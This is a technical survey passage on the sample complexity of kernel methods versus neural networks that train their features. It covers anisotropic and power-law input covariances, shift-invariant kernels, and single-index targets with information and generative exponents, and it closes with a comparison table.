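These bounds count against kernels only if other methods can do better with the same data. No method can when the target is a random cubic in dimension 100, meaning a polynomial of degree exactly three whose D₃ = 171,600 coefficients are independent Gaussians of equal variance. Each noiseless label gives one linear equation for the coefficients, so n labels leave D₃ − n directions undetermined. Even with unlimited computing power, the best possible predictor therefore has an expected error of 1 − n/D₃ times the target's mass, which equals the lower bound for kernels. With 100,000 samples, this error is about 42% of the target's mass.

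With noisy labels, some error remains even when n exceeds the number of coefficients, which is about d^k/k! for a polynomial of degree up to k. Least squares has an error proportional to the number of coefficients divided by n, and no method can guarantee a better order than d^k/n for all such polynomials. Yang and Li (2026) prove in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* that a two-layer ReLU network can reach this rate, up to a factor that depends only on the allowed probability of failure. Nichani and colleagues had earlier proved a guarantee of order √(d^k/n) for networks.

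Yang and Li add frozen features to the network because the tangent kernel of a plain ReLU network misses odd-degree polynomials of degree three and above. At each training step, they project the prediction errors onto the leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel matrix, keeping as many as there are independent polynomials of degree up to k. If k is unknown, they choose it by comparing training errors.

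For known k, this is close to a fixed-feature method, although the paper describes it as feature learning. The eigenvectors depend on the training inputs but not the labels, and in the proof the weights stay so near their initial values that the network is almost a kernel predictor. The sample size must be at least of order d^(2k), and the required width is of order (n/d^k)^(25/2) d^(5/2). For quadratics (k = 2) in dimension 100, this means 10⁸ samples and, ignoring constants, 10⁵⁵ neurons.

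The guarantee also covers only targets whose norm in the tangent kernel's function space is at most a constant. A degree-k function of mass one has a squared norm of at least D_k, so the degree-k part of an allowed target has mass at most of order d^(−k). The error bound d^k/n falls to d^(−k) at n = d^(2k), which is where the theorem starts to apply. Within this class, features that barely change during training achieve nearly the best possible rate.

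In high dimension, the target x₁³ − 3x₁ and its rotated copies are each essentially He₃(⟨w, x⟩) for some unit vector w, so a learner that knows this form has only about d numbers to find. A rotationally invariant kernel cannot use this structure. For random training inputs, the span of the n kernel functions captures the same expected share of every degree-three target of mass one, whether the target depends on one direction or has 171,600 unrelated coefficients. Networks that train their first layer can need far fewer samples on such single-index targets.

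Even a simple search for relevant coordinates can reduce a kernel model's error. Donhauser and colleagues took 500 samples of a noisy quadratic target that depends on eight coordinates, and fitted it using more and more of the available coordinates. The error fell until all eight were included, then rose as irrelevant ones were added. They saw the same U-shaped error curve on a housing-price dataset with 372 samples and 107 features, where a greedy procedure chose the order in which to add features.

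## How structure in the data weakens the bounds

The theorems on polynomial degrees assume that the inputs vary equally in all d directions, but photographs don't, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Most of the variance lies in smooth, low-frequency patterns, and what a picture shows also depends mostly on these patterns. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to explain why several experimenters could replace networks with kernels on image tasks and lose little accuracy, even though kernel methods provably fail on simple targets in high dimension.

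### Strong and weak directions

In their "spiked covariates" model, the input has variance r² ≥ 1 in each of d₀ signal directions and variance 1 in each of the other d − d₀ directions. Within each group it is uniform on a sphere. The target depends only on the signal coordinates, and the learner does not know which directions these are. In the bounds for fixed-feature methods, a smaller number then takes the place of d, the effective dimension

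d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

This equals d at r = 1, falls as r grows, and stays at d₀ once r² exceeds d/d₀. Beyond that point, KRR performs as well, to leading order, as it would using only the signal directions.

The formula comes from the kernel's eigenvalues. Each signal direction contributes a share r²/R of the total variance R = r²d₀ + d − d₀. A product of ℓ signal coordinates therefore has an eigenvalue of order (r²/R)^ℓ, instead of the 1/d^ℓ for isotropic data, and KRR needs n well above (R/r²)^ℓ to learn it. R/r² equals d₀ + (d − d₀)/r², which lies between d_eff and 2d_eff.

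Ghorbani and colleagues prove the following thresholds for sizes well inside each range. For the RF and NT rows, they assume unlimited data, smooth activations, and conditions on the Hermite coefficients like those in the isotropic theorems.

| Method | Size | Degrees it fits |
|---|---|---|
| KRR | n between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1) | up to ℓ |
| RF | N between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1) | up to ℓ |
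| NT | N between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1) | up to ℓ + 1 |
| Network with the best weights | N between d₀^ℓ and d₀^(ℓ+1) | at least up to ℓ + 1 |

For the first three methods, the error equals the target's mass above the stated degree, up to vanishing terms. The last row gives only an upper bound on the error. In its proof, all the first-layer weights lie in the signal directions, and the neurons come in almost identical pairs. The difference between σ(⟨w + εa, x⟩) and σ(⟨w, x⟩), divided by ε, tends to the NT feature ⟨a, x⟩σ′(⟨w, x⟩) as ε → 0, so N neurons can approximate an NT model with N/2 neurons on d₀ coordinates. The smallest error a network can reach does not depend on r, since its weights can undo any rescaling of the signal coordinates.

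Uneven variances also mean that RF and NT no longer perform equally well at the same parameter count. To fit polynomials of degree ℓ + 1, RF needs about d_eff^(ℓ+1) parameters, while NT needs about d_eff^ℓ · d, because each NT neuron still has d parameters but only about d_eff of them help.

### A case with 1,024 dimensions

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the predictions with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. The table gives the thresholds d_eff^ℓ for three values of r².

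| r² | Share of variance in the 16 signal directions | d_eff | Samples for degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 1.1 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 8 | 11% | 128 | 16,384 | 2.1 million | 268 million |
| 64 | 50% | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 65,536 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem ignores constant factors. At r² = 64, for example, the inverse share R/r² is 32 rather than 16, which alone would multiply the threshold for degree four by 16. Even a modest imbalance of r² = 8, which leaves nearly nine tenths of the variance in directions irrelevant to the target, makes the threshold for quadratics 64 times lower. In the theorem, r² matters only if it grows like a power of d, but that condition means little in a fixed dimension, since 8 can be written as 1,024^0.3.

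The degree-3 column also gives the number of neurons RF needs for a cubic target, and the degree-2 column gives the number NT needs for the same target. A network with well-chosen weights needs about 16² = 256 neurons in every row.

The simulated target had equal mass at degrees two, three and four and none at degree one. The thresholds imply that KRR with 100,000 samples, the most Ghorbani and colleagues tried for it, has an error equal to the target's whole mass for r² = 1 and two thirds of it for r² = 8. In the experiments, the error of KRR with the NT kernel fell below that of the best degree-ℓ polynomial at roughly n = d_eff^ℓ. Curves for different r nearly coincided when plotted against log n / log d_eff. A similar rescaling lined up the curves for RF and NT at different widths.

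A trained network with 4,096 neurons had a much lower test error than KRR on the same data. Its error also rose as r fell, though more slowly. The theorem on networks cannot explain this rise because it covers only the best possible weights, which do equally well for every r. Finding 16 directions among 1,024 from limited data is presumably harder when they do not stand out by their variance.

### Adding noise to images

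If kernels do well on images because the variance is concentrated in the relevant directions, then spreading the variance out should hurt them more than it hurts networks. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 784 pixels each. They split every training and test image into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, added Gaussian noise to the high frequencies, transformed back and rescaled all images to the same length. The unchanged frequencies hold over 95% of the variation in the original data. The noise strength τ is the length of the noise vector divided by that of the image, so at τ = 3 the noise has nine times the image's squared length.

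Ghorbani and colleagues compared a two-layer ReLU network and an NT model, both with 4,096 neurons, with an RF model of 321,126 neurons, which has about the same number of parameters. They also fitted KRR with the infinite-width RF and NT kernels, a linear model and a quadratic one. Without noise, every model except the linear one reached a similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the accuracy of RF, NT and both kernel methods fell quickly. The network also lost accuracy but stayed well ahead. The plots of these results cover accuracies from 82% to 92%, so even the large gaps are several percentage points.

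A second experiment used greyscale versions of the airplane and cat photographs in CIFAR-10. With 10,000 training images, the network's accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher than that of KRR with the NT kernel on clean images and 4.5 points higher at τ = 3. On the 2,000 test images, these gaps amount to 12 and 90 images. The first gap is too small to say much about which method is better.

The opposite change has the same effect. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the images' low frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance, leaving the high frequencies unchanged. The variance is then about as uneven across directions as before, but the directions with the most variance no longer carry information about the label. They compared two- and three-layer networks with their tangent kernels on Fashion-MNIST, and Myrtle-5, a small convolutional network, with its tangent kernel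 on CIFAR-10. The kernels performed almost as well as the networks on the original images but fell behind as the noise replaced more frequencies. Uneven variance therefore helps a kernel only if the label depends on the high-variance directions.

Someone who knows where the noise is can filter it out before computing the kernel, which in the spiked model restores an effective dimension of d₀. These results therefore don't show that kernels cannot handle noisy images. The experiments concern kernels built without knowledge of which directions matter, so they weight directions by their variance.

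### Variances that follow a power law

The variances of real image data fall off gradually across directions, not in two levels. A common model makes the variance in the j-th direction proportional to j^(−α), where α = 0 is the isotropic case. The effective dimension is then, more generally, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. It is about d^(1−α)/(1 − α) for α below 1 and stays bounded as d grows for α above 1.

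Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, worked out how the variances σ₁, …, σ_d determine the eigenvalues of an inner-product kernel for Gaussian inputs. Each product of coordinates has one eigenvalue, which equals the product of their variances up to constant factors. KRR recovers the corresponding component when this eigenvalue is well above 1/n. Their error theorem covers α < 1 and uses a kernel built directly from Hermite polynomials, because nobody has exact formulas for the eigenfunctions of ordinary inner-product kernels on such data.

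For d = 1,000 and α = 1/2, the effective dimension is 62. Learning a quadratic function of the first coordinate takes on the order of 62², or about 3,800, samples, compared with a million for isotropic data. A quadratic function of the last coordinate still takes on the order of d² samples. That coordinate has about half the average variance, so the same eigenvalue formula gives a threshold of about 3.8 million samples. Wortsman and Loureiro conclude that the isotropic case is the worst one, which is true of the power of d but not of the constant.

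The same contrast appeared in simulations with d = 100 and targets containing terms of degree one to three. When the target depended on the first coordinate, the error levelled off for isotropic data but approached zero at α = 0.9 over the same range of sample sizes. When the target depended on the last coordinate, the error levelled off at the same value for every α.

Most targets lie between these extremes. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, extended the theory to ordinary polynomial kernels and described the target by a second exponent, ω. The coefficient of a product of coordinates i₁, …, i_m is proportional to (i₁ ⋯ i_m)^(−ω), so a larger ω puts more of the target on the strong directions. For α < 1 there is a sharp change at ω = 1/2:

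- If ω > 1/2, KRR learns the degree-m part from about d^(m(1−α)) samples.
- If ω < 1/2, it needs about d^m, as with isotropic data.

The threshold is at ω = 1/2 because the squared coefficients fall like i^(−2ω), and their sum converges only when ω > 1/2. In that case, a few leading coordinates hold most of the target's mass. When ω < 1/2, most of the mass is spread over the many weak coordinates, and the strong ones do not improve the kernel's exponent.

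If v points in a random direction in a single-index target g(⟨v, x⟩), each coordinate contributes to ⟨v, x⟩ in proportion to its variance on average, which gives ω = α/2. This is less than 1/2 for every α below 1, so the power of d is the same as for isotropic data. In the example with d = 1,000 and α = 1/2, the ten highest-variance coordinates contribute only 8% of the variance of ⟨v, x⟩. Weakly uneven variances therefore leave kernels in the standard hard case unless v is aligned with the high-variance coordinates. This step relies on an unproved conjecture of Rizzi and colleagues that Hermite polynomials can replace the kernel's eigenfunctions when calculating the error.

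The error caused by label noise still peaks at n of order d, d², d³ and so on, even when the kernel has learned the target's degree-m part from far fewer samples. At n of order dᵐ, the kernel starts to fit the bulk of the degree-m polynomials, nearly all of which involve weak directions and contribute little to an aligned target. The peaks shrink as α approaches 1.

For α > 1 the picture is closer to classical statistics in low dimension. A single-index target in a random direction now has exponent ω = α/2, which exceeds 1/2, and without a penalty its noise-free error falls like n^(−(α−1)). This rate holds for every α > 1, because faster decay of the target stops helping only at ω = α + 1/2, which is always larger than α/2. Targets confined to the weakest directions stay hard. Noise is also more of a problem than on isotropic data, where interpolating noisy labels added almost no error when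 n was between whole powers of d. With no penalty, the noise contribution to the error now levels off at a constant as n grows, whereas a fixed positive penalty makes it fall like n^(−1+1/α), up to logarithms.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, tested the same idea on images, which are not Gaussian. They used CIFAR-5m (a much enlarged relative of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They treated the kernel's eigenfunctions as Hermite polynomials in the principal directions of the data, with eigenvalues given by products of the variances. They predicted how the test error of KRR falls with n, including the constant factors, using only the covariance matrix of the images and the target's Hermite coefficients. They proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and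 checked it empirically on images. Their results are the best evidence so far that variance and alignment explain how well rotationally invariant kernels do on real images.

### Kernels that know about shifts

Variance is not the only structure in images. Moving an object a few pixels to the left does not change what it is, and a kernel can have this knowledge built in. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, calculated what that saves. They averaged an inner-product kernel over all d cyclic shifts of a one-dimensional image,

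K_inv(x, x′) = (1/d) Σ_g h(⟨x, g·x′⟩/d),

where g·x′ is x′ shifted by some number of positions, with the pixels that fall off one end returning at the other. Every function in the resulting kernel space is unchanged by shifts. An infinitely wide convolutional network that averages its outputs over all positions has a tangent kernel of this kind.

When the target is shift-invariant, averaging the kernel over shifts reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of d. KRR with the averaged kernel fits the degree-ℓ part of the target once n is well above d^(ℓ−1), instead of d^ℓ. Random features averaged in the same way need d times fewer neurons. Both savings occur because shift-invariant polynomials span a much smaller space than all polynomials of the same degree. In dimension 100, they span only 1,716 of the 171,600 dimensions of the degree-three space.

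The saving also follows from the built-in penalty that a kernel's high-degree components create. This penalty comes from the similarity of each image to itself. In the averaged kernel, only one of the d shifted copies closely matches the original, so the penalty shrinks by a factor of about d. Averaging leaves the eigenvalue of an invariant polynomial unchanged, so the number of samples needed to overcome the penalty also shrinks by a factor of about d, provided the explicit penalty is small enough.

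The gain depends on how many independent invariant polynomials remain, not on the size of the symmetry group. Mei and colleagues also consider signals with d nonzero frequencies and shifts by any real distance. There are infinitely many such shifts, but the gain is still d.

Training an ordinary kernel on all d shifted copies of every image gives exactly the same predictor as the averaged kernel. Fitting an ordinary kernel to the original images and then averaging its predictions over shifts brings no significant gain, because with too few samples the kernel shrinks the degree-ℓ part of its prediction almost to zero, which averaging does not restore.

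Saving a factor of d lowers the exponent by only one, so learning a shift-invariant cubic still takes about d² samples. The calculation also assumes that inputs are uniform on a sphere or on sign vectors, where a shifted image is nearly orthogonal to the original. A photograph shifted by one pixel looks almost the same, so the shifted copies add less information and the gain on real images may be smaller. The filters in this theorem cover the whole image, whereas practical convolutional networks use short filters that cover a few neighbouring pixels at a time.

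In the classical setting, where the dimension is fixed, *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) shows that for smooth targets on curved spaces, invariance can multiply the effective number of samples and can also lower the dimension in the exponent of the error rate. Lowering the dimension requires a continuous symmetry. For example, a function on an ordinary sphere that is unchanged by rotation about the vertical axis depends only on latitude, so a two-dimensional problem becomes one-dimensional.

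### Networks and their tangent kernels on real images

According to Ghorbani and colleagues, many studies had found by 2020 that suitable kernels performed nearly as well as neural networks, but at least two had found larger gaps for convolutional networks. In one of these, from 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. The kernel reached about 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, roughly six percentage points below a trained network of the same design without extras such as batch normalization.

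The gap between networks and their tangent kernels depends on the amount of data, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared the two over a range of sample sizes. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network (a type of convolutional network) and its kernel improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 images. On two synthetic targets, fully connected networks began to outperform their kernels after about 1,000 samples, and the networks' errors became orders of magnitude smaller.

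The lower bounds predict the gap on the synthetic targets. One target is a sum of eight products of coordinates, the longest of which involves seven coordinates, with inputs drawn uniformly from the sign vectors in 30 dimensions. There are 2,035,800 products of that length, and the tangent kernel of a fully connected network weights them all equally at initialization. The dimension count therefore implies that, with 20,000 samples, the kernel's expected error on this term is at least 99% of the term's mass, or about an eighth of the whole target's mass. Göring and colleagues report a test loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷ at that sample size for a network with 2,000 neurons per layer.

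The other synthetic target is a degree-five polynomial in three hidden directions of a 20-dimensional Gaussian input. Once the three directions are known, 56 coefficients describe it. A rotationally invariant kernel does not benefit from this low-dimensional structure, and there are 42,504 linearly independent polynomials of degree five in 20 variables, so the theory again predicts slow learning.

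For CIFAR-10, the theory explains why the gap starts small. Göring and colleagues measured how much of each target lies in the leading eigenfunctions of the kernel, and correctly predicted from this that the kernel would do much better on CIFAR-10 than on the sum of products. But the theory does not predict when the network starts to outperform the kernel on real images or by how much, because the gap is the kernel's error minus the network's and only the kernel's error has a quantitative theory. The formulas of Karkada and colleagues are for rotationally invariant kernels, which excludes the tangent kernels of convolutional networks. The theorem for networks in the spiked model covers what they can represent, but not what they learn from n samples. Karkada and colleagues did find that fully connected networks in the feature-learning regime learn the Hermite polynomials of CIFAR-5m in the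 order their kernel theory predicts.

Göring and colleagues argue that the amount by which a network's features change is a poor measure of how much feature learning contributes to any remaining gap, because it does not reliably indicate whether the new features are useful. They trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones, from which nothing general can be learned. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the tangent kernel during training did not distinguish the two cases. On the sum of products, the kernel changed more for correct labels from about 3,000 samples onwards, but this difference vanished when they multiplied the network's output by 100, although the test error hardly changed. Measures based on the last hidden layer also failed to separate correct from shuffled labels.

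A network whose tangent kernel stays constant during training is itself a kernel predictor, apart from its starting function, so a network must change its features to beat its tangent kernel. Changing them does not guarantee an advantage. Leonardo Petrini and colleagues found in 2022 that learning sparse features can lead to overfitting, so the fixed kernel may be the better choice on some tasks.

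## What training the first layer gains on the same targets

A fixed-feature method needs enough features or samples to cover every polynomial of the target's degree, even if the target depends on a single direction. A network that trains its first layer can learn that direction. If f(x) = g(⟨w\*, x⟩) for a hidden unit vector w\*, then once the network has found w\*, it only has to fit the one-variable function g, which takes a modest number of random features. Most of the data then goes into finding w\*. Theorists have worked out how much data this takes for standard Gaussian inputs, and the amount depends on the link function g and on how training uses the samples.

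### What the first gradient step contains

Consider a two-layer network with twinned neurons, so that its output starts at zero. With squared loss, a gradient step then moves a neuron's weight vector w by a multiple of

a · E[f(x) σ′(⟨w, x⟩) x],

where a is the neuron's output weight and the average runs over all inputs. For a unit vector w, integration by parts splits this average into a multiple of w, which does not turn the neuron, and a multiple of w\*, which does. The coefficient of w\* is

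μ₁ν₁ + μ₂ν₂ α + μ₃ν₃ α²/2 + μ₄ν₄ α³/6 + …,

where μₖ and νₖ are the k-th Hermite coefficients of the link g and the activation σ, and α = ⟨w, w\*⟩ is the overlap between the neuron and the hidden direction. A random unit vector has an overlap of about 1/√d, so each further degree shrinks the signal by a factor of √d.

In practice the step uses an average over n samples. Each sample contributes a vector of length about √d, so the random error in the average has length about √(d/n). The degree-k signal has size d^(−(k−1)/2), which is larger than this error once n exceeds d^k. In dimension 100, the quadratic part of a target becomes detectable at around 10,000 samples, and the cubic part at around a million.

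Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, used this calculation to prove a guarantee for training. Their targets are polynomials of degree p that depend on r hidden directions, with r much smaller than d. Before the step, they subtract the best linear fit from the labels, because the degree-one term would otherwise dominate and pull every neuron along the same line. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) shows that a single very large step on a target with a linear part finds only one direction, however much data it uses.

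With the linear part gone, the largest remaining term is a · Hw/√(2π), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, averaged over the inputs. Since f does not change in directions orthogonal to the hidden ones, Hw lies in the hidden subspace. For a single-index target, H = μ₂ w\*w\*ᵀ, and Hw is a multiple of w\*. For several hidden directions, the theorem assumes that H has rank r, so that the vectors Hw from different random starting vectors w together span the hidden subspace. This term has length of order 1/√d, and the rest of the average gradient is of order √r/d. A learning rate of order √d gives the new weight vectors a length of order one, and a weight penalty in the same step cancels the old weights.

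### Why refitting the output layer is then enough

After this step, the network is again an RF model, but its random weight vectors now lie almost entirely in the hidden subspace. For a single-index target, every neuron computes roughly σ(c⟨w\*, x⟩ + b), with its own random scale c and bias b. Damian and colleagues then draw new biases, freeze the first layer, and fit the output weights with a ridge penalty. Fitting a degree-p polynomial with random features takes on the order of r^p neurons and samples in r dimensions, compared with d^p in d dimensions.

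Altogether the procedure needs

n ≈ d²r + d r^p

samples and about r^p neurons, up to logarithms and a factor that grows when the eigenvalues of H are very unequal. Using fresh samples for the second stage reduces the second term to r^p. With d = 100, r = 3 and p = 4, the formula gives 38,100 samples. A rotationally invariant kernel needs a number comparable to the 4.4 million independent polynomials of degree four.

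Damian and colleagues tested this in dimension 10 with the target He₂(x₁)/2 + He₄(x₁)/(4√3), which has half its mass at degree two and half at degree four. RF and NT learned the quadratic half and then stalled at an error of 0.5. The error of the network fell from 1 to nearly zero without stopping at 0.5, because the quadratic part had already revealed the direction and the quartic part then cost little extra. (The sample counts leave out a holdout set of 100,000 examples, which the researchers used to tune the penalty for every method.)

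The learned features also help with other targets that share the hidden directions. In a second experiment, the network was trained on a target that was half quadratic and half cubic, and its output weights were then refitted to a purely cubic target in the same direction. If the network had trained on d² or more samples of the original target, a few samples of the new target were enough to beat the trivial predictor. If it had trained on d or fewer, refitting took about d³ samples, as many as a kernel would need.

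The theorem does not cover the purely cubic target He₃(⟨w\*, x⟩). The target's average second derivative is zero, so H = 0 and the leading term vanishes. One can still find the direction, but not with d² samples and a single step of this kind.

### The information exponent

The information exponent of a link function g is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 whose Hermite coefficient μₖ is nonzero. It is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for z² and |z|, and k for Heₖ. When the overlap α is small, the first nonzero term in the gradient dominates, so the information exponent determines how strong the signal is at the start of training.

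Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out what this means for online gradient descent, which takes one small step per sample and never uses a sample again. Applied to single-index targets, their theorem concerns one neuron whose activation is the true link g and whose weight vector stays on the unit sphere. The number of samples needed to find w\* is of order

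- d for k = 1,
- d log d for k = 2, where the proof of success requires another factor of log d,
- d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, where it requires an extra factor of (log d)².

With far fewer samples, the overlap never rises noticeably above zero. This lower bound holds for a wide range of step sizes but does not cover other training methods.

A short calculation explains the exponent k − 1. The useful part of each gradient has size α^(k−1), and the squared length of the noise is about d. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, show that with the best step size the overlap then grows like

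dα/dt = α^(2k−3)/d,

where t counts samples and constants are left out. Starting from α = 1/√d, the solution for k ≥ 3 takes a time of order d · d^(k−2) = d^(k−1) to reach a constant. (The paper prints an exponent that would give d^k at this step, though its final result is the correct one.) For k = 2 the growth is exponential, which gives d log d.

The overlap grows very slowly at first. According to the equation, with k = 3 and d = 100, it takes 4,950 samples to grow from 0.1 to 1, and 3,750 of those are needed just to reach 0.2. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that for every k ≥ 2, the share of the data used after the neuron's overlap becomes noticeable tends to zero as d grows.

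A better starting point therefore reduces the number of samples needed. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a learner that already knows an s-dimensional subspace containing w\*, for example from earlier training on related tasks. Starting inside that subspace raises the initial overlap to 1/√s, and they prove that about d^(k/2) s^((k−2)/2) samples then suffice for a polynomial link with k > 2. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and k = 3, that is about 10⁷ samples instead of 10⁸.

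### Smoothing the loss

Damian, Nichani and colleagues reduced the requirement from d^(k−1) to d^(k/2) by averaging the loss at each weight vector w over the points (w + λz)/‖w + λz‖, where z is a random unit vector orthogonal to w. With λ = d^(1/4), these points are almost at right angles to w, so the average covers a wide region of the sphere.

Smoothing weakens the useful part of the gradient, but as long as the overlap is below λ/√d it weakens the noise even more. For k = 3, the squared ratio of signal to noise in one sample rises from d^(−3) to d^(−2) at the start of training. In total, the smoothed method needs about

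d^(k−1) λ^(−2(k−2)) + d/ε

samples to reach a loss of ε, and setting λ = d^(1/4) turns the first term into d^(k/2). The theorem assumes a known link g with k ≥ 3 and a starting vector on the correct side of the sphere. In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5 and dimensions from 256 to 8,192, the number of samples grew like a power of d close to k/2.

This is the best possible rate for a broad class of statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which receive only averages over the data, each with an error of up to τ. In a correlational SQ algorithm, every query is for the average of y·h(x) for some function h. Gradient descent on squared loss looks like one, because the labels enter the average gradient only through products of this form.

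The lower bound for correlational queries again uses nearly orthogonal functions. The normalized functions Heₖ(⟨u, x⟩) and Heₖ(⟨v, x⟩) have correlation ⟨u, v⟩^k, and there are very many directions whose pairwise inner products are about 1/√d. The corresponding functions have correlations of about d^(−k/2), so a correlational algorithm can tell them apart with a moderate number of queries only if τ is at most about d^(−k/4). An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, and matching this to τ suggests n ≈ d^(k/2). A kernel needs about d^k samples for the same family.

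Converting τ to n is a rule of thumb, because the bound lets an adversary choose the errors, while sampling errors are random. More importantly, ordinary training does not satisfy the bound's assumptions once it uses the same sample twice.

### Transforming the labels

General SQ algorithms may also apply a function to the label before computing correlations. The generative exponent s of a link function is the smallest information exponent one can obtain by replacing y with T(y), where T can be any function for which T(y) has a finite mean square. Since T(y) = y is allowed, s is never larger than k.

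For g = He₃, the information exponent is 3. Let Z be a standard Gaussian variable and y = Z³ − 3Z. Squaring the label gives a correlation with the degree-two polynomial, E[y²(Z² − 1)] = 36. Cubing it gives

E[y³Z] = E[Z¹⁰ − 9Z⁸ + 27Z⁶ − 27Z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

The cubed labels have a linear part, so the generative exponent is 1. A learner can average y³x over the samples to get a vector that points towards w\*. This takes on the order of d samples, while every rotationally invariant kernel needs about d³.

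For the link g(z) = z²e^(−z²), by contrast, the information exponent is 4 and no transformation of y lowers it. The odd coefficients vanish because g is even, the second is also zero, and the fourth is −4/(9√3), or about −0.26. Each label y between 0 and 1/e comes from one positive z below 1, one above 1, and their mirror images. The average of Z² − 1 over all inputs with the same label weights each z by e^(−z²/2)/|g′(z)|. Because g′(z) = 2z(1 − z²)e^(−z²), the weighted value of z² − 1 is −1/(2√y) at the smaller positive z and +1/(2√y) at the larger one. These cancel for every label, so no function of y correlates with Z² − 1, and the generative exponent is also 4.

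In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) introduced this exponent and proved that SQ algorithms with polynomially many queries need about d^(s/2) samples. They found the same threshold for tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data, a common stand-in for all efficient algorithms. If s is at least 2, an efficient method reaches this threshold up to constants. It transforms the labels and then, when s is even, computes the leading eigenvector of a d × d matrix. Exhaustive search over directions needs only about d samples for any s.

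Every polynomial link has generative exponent s = 1 or s = 2, and s = 2 only if the polynomial is even. High-degree polynomials are therefore hard for kernels but not for SQ algorithms. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues construct smooth links with any generative exponent, so some links are harder for SQ algorithms than any polynomial.

### Using each sample more than once

A network trained on squared loss can transform the labels without any change to the loss. The mechanism already appears in two gradient steps on one example (x, y) by a neuron that starts at zero. If we keep only the part of the gradient that involves the label, as Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, do to illustrate the idea, the first step gives w = ησ′(0) y x, where η is the learning rate. The second step adds

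η y σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖² y) x.

With η of order 1/d, the factor η‖x‖² is of order one, and the label now appears inside the nonlinear function σ′. Expanding σ′ as a power series gives terms in y, y², y³ and so on. For g = He₃, the y³ term is the one that points towards w\*. On a new example x′, the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩, which is only of order √d, would replace ‖x‖², and the effect would nearly disappear.

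Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on the same batch of order d samples are enough to reach a noticeable overlap for a large class of targets. In their simulations with d = 5,000 and 15,000 samples, a neuron trained on He₃ picked up the hidden direction on the second step, while the same neuron with a fresh batch at each step learned nothing. On He₄, neither version made progress. For even links no transformation of the label has a linear part, and the theorem rules out success in any fixed number of steps. (The theorem requires a smooth activation, whereas the simulated neuron was a ReLU.)

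A network can overlap with w\* and still have a large test error. Lee and colleagues proved that theirs reaches a small test error on any polynomial single-index target from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, with a number of neurons that grows only logarithmically with d. Their method trains longer on even links to get past the obstacle that stops a fixed number of steps. For links with s > 2, the guarantee requires about d^(s−1) samples. This work and that of Dandi and colleagues both contradict a 2023 conjecture that no amount of reuse could beat d^(k/2).

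Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on He₃. Taking repeated steps on one fixed dataset, the network reached a low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to d. With online training, it did not find the direction even with more than d² samples. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) analyses a method that processes each sample twice in a row and reports a similar effect in standard multi-pass training, where the repeats are far apart.

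For s ≥ 3, this left a gap between d^(s−1) for networks and d^(s/2) for the eigenvector method. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) closed it in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* by combining transformed labels with random perturbations of the weights, which act as smoothing. Their two-layer network aligns its first-layer weights with w\* from about d^(s/2) samples, or d if that is larger, even when the link is unknown. For the link z²e^(−z²), the number of samples in their experiment grew roughly like d², matching the theory.

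The same paper treats hidden directions with only m nonzero coordinates, for m well below √d, and reduces the number of samples needed to about m^s. For s = 4, m = 10 and d = 1,000, this is 10,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. A rotationally invariant kernel does not benefit from sparsity, because rotating the target does not change the kernel's expected error.

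### The sample sizes side by side

The table gives the number of samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for a single-index target with information exponent k and generative exponent s.

| Method | Samples | For He₃ | For z²e^(−z²) | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRR with a rotationally invariant kernel | d^p for a link of degree p | d³ | d⁸ to halve the error | Kernel has weight at every degree it must fit |
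| One large gradient step, then refitting the output layer | d^k | d³ | d⁴ | Suitable activation, output starts at zero |
| Online gradient descent | d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3 | d² | d³ | One neuron, known link |
| Online gradient descent on a smoothed loss | d^(k/2) for k ≥ 3 | d^1.5 | d² | One neuron, known link |
| Gradient descent with reused samples | d^(s−1), at least d | d | d³ | Special activations, layers trained one after the other |
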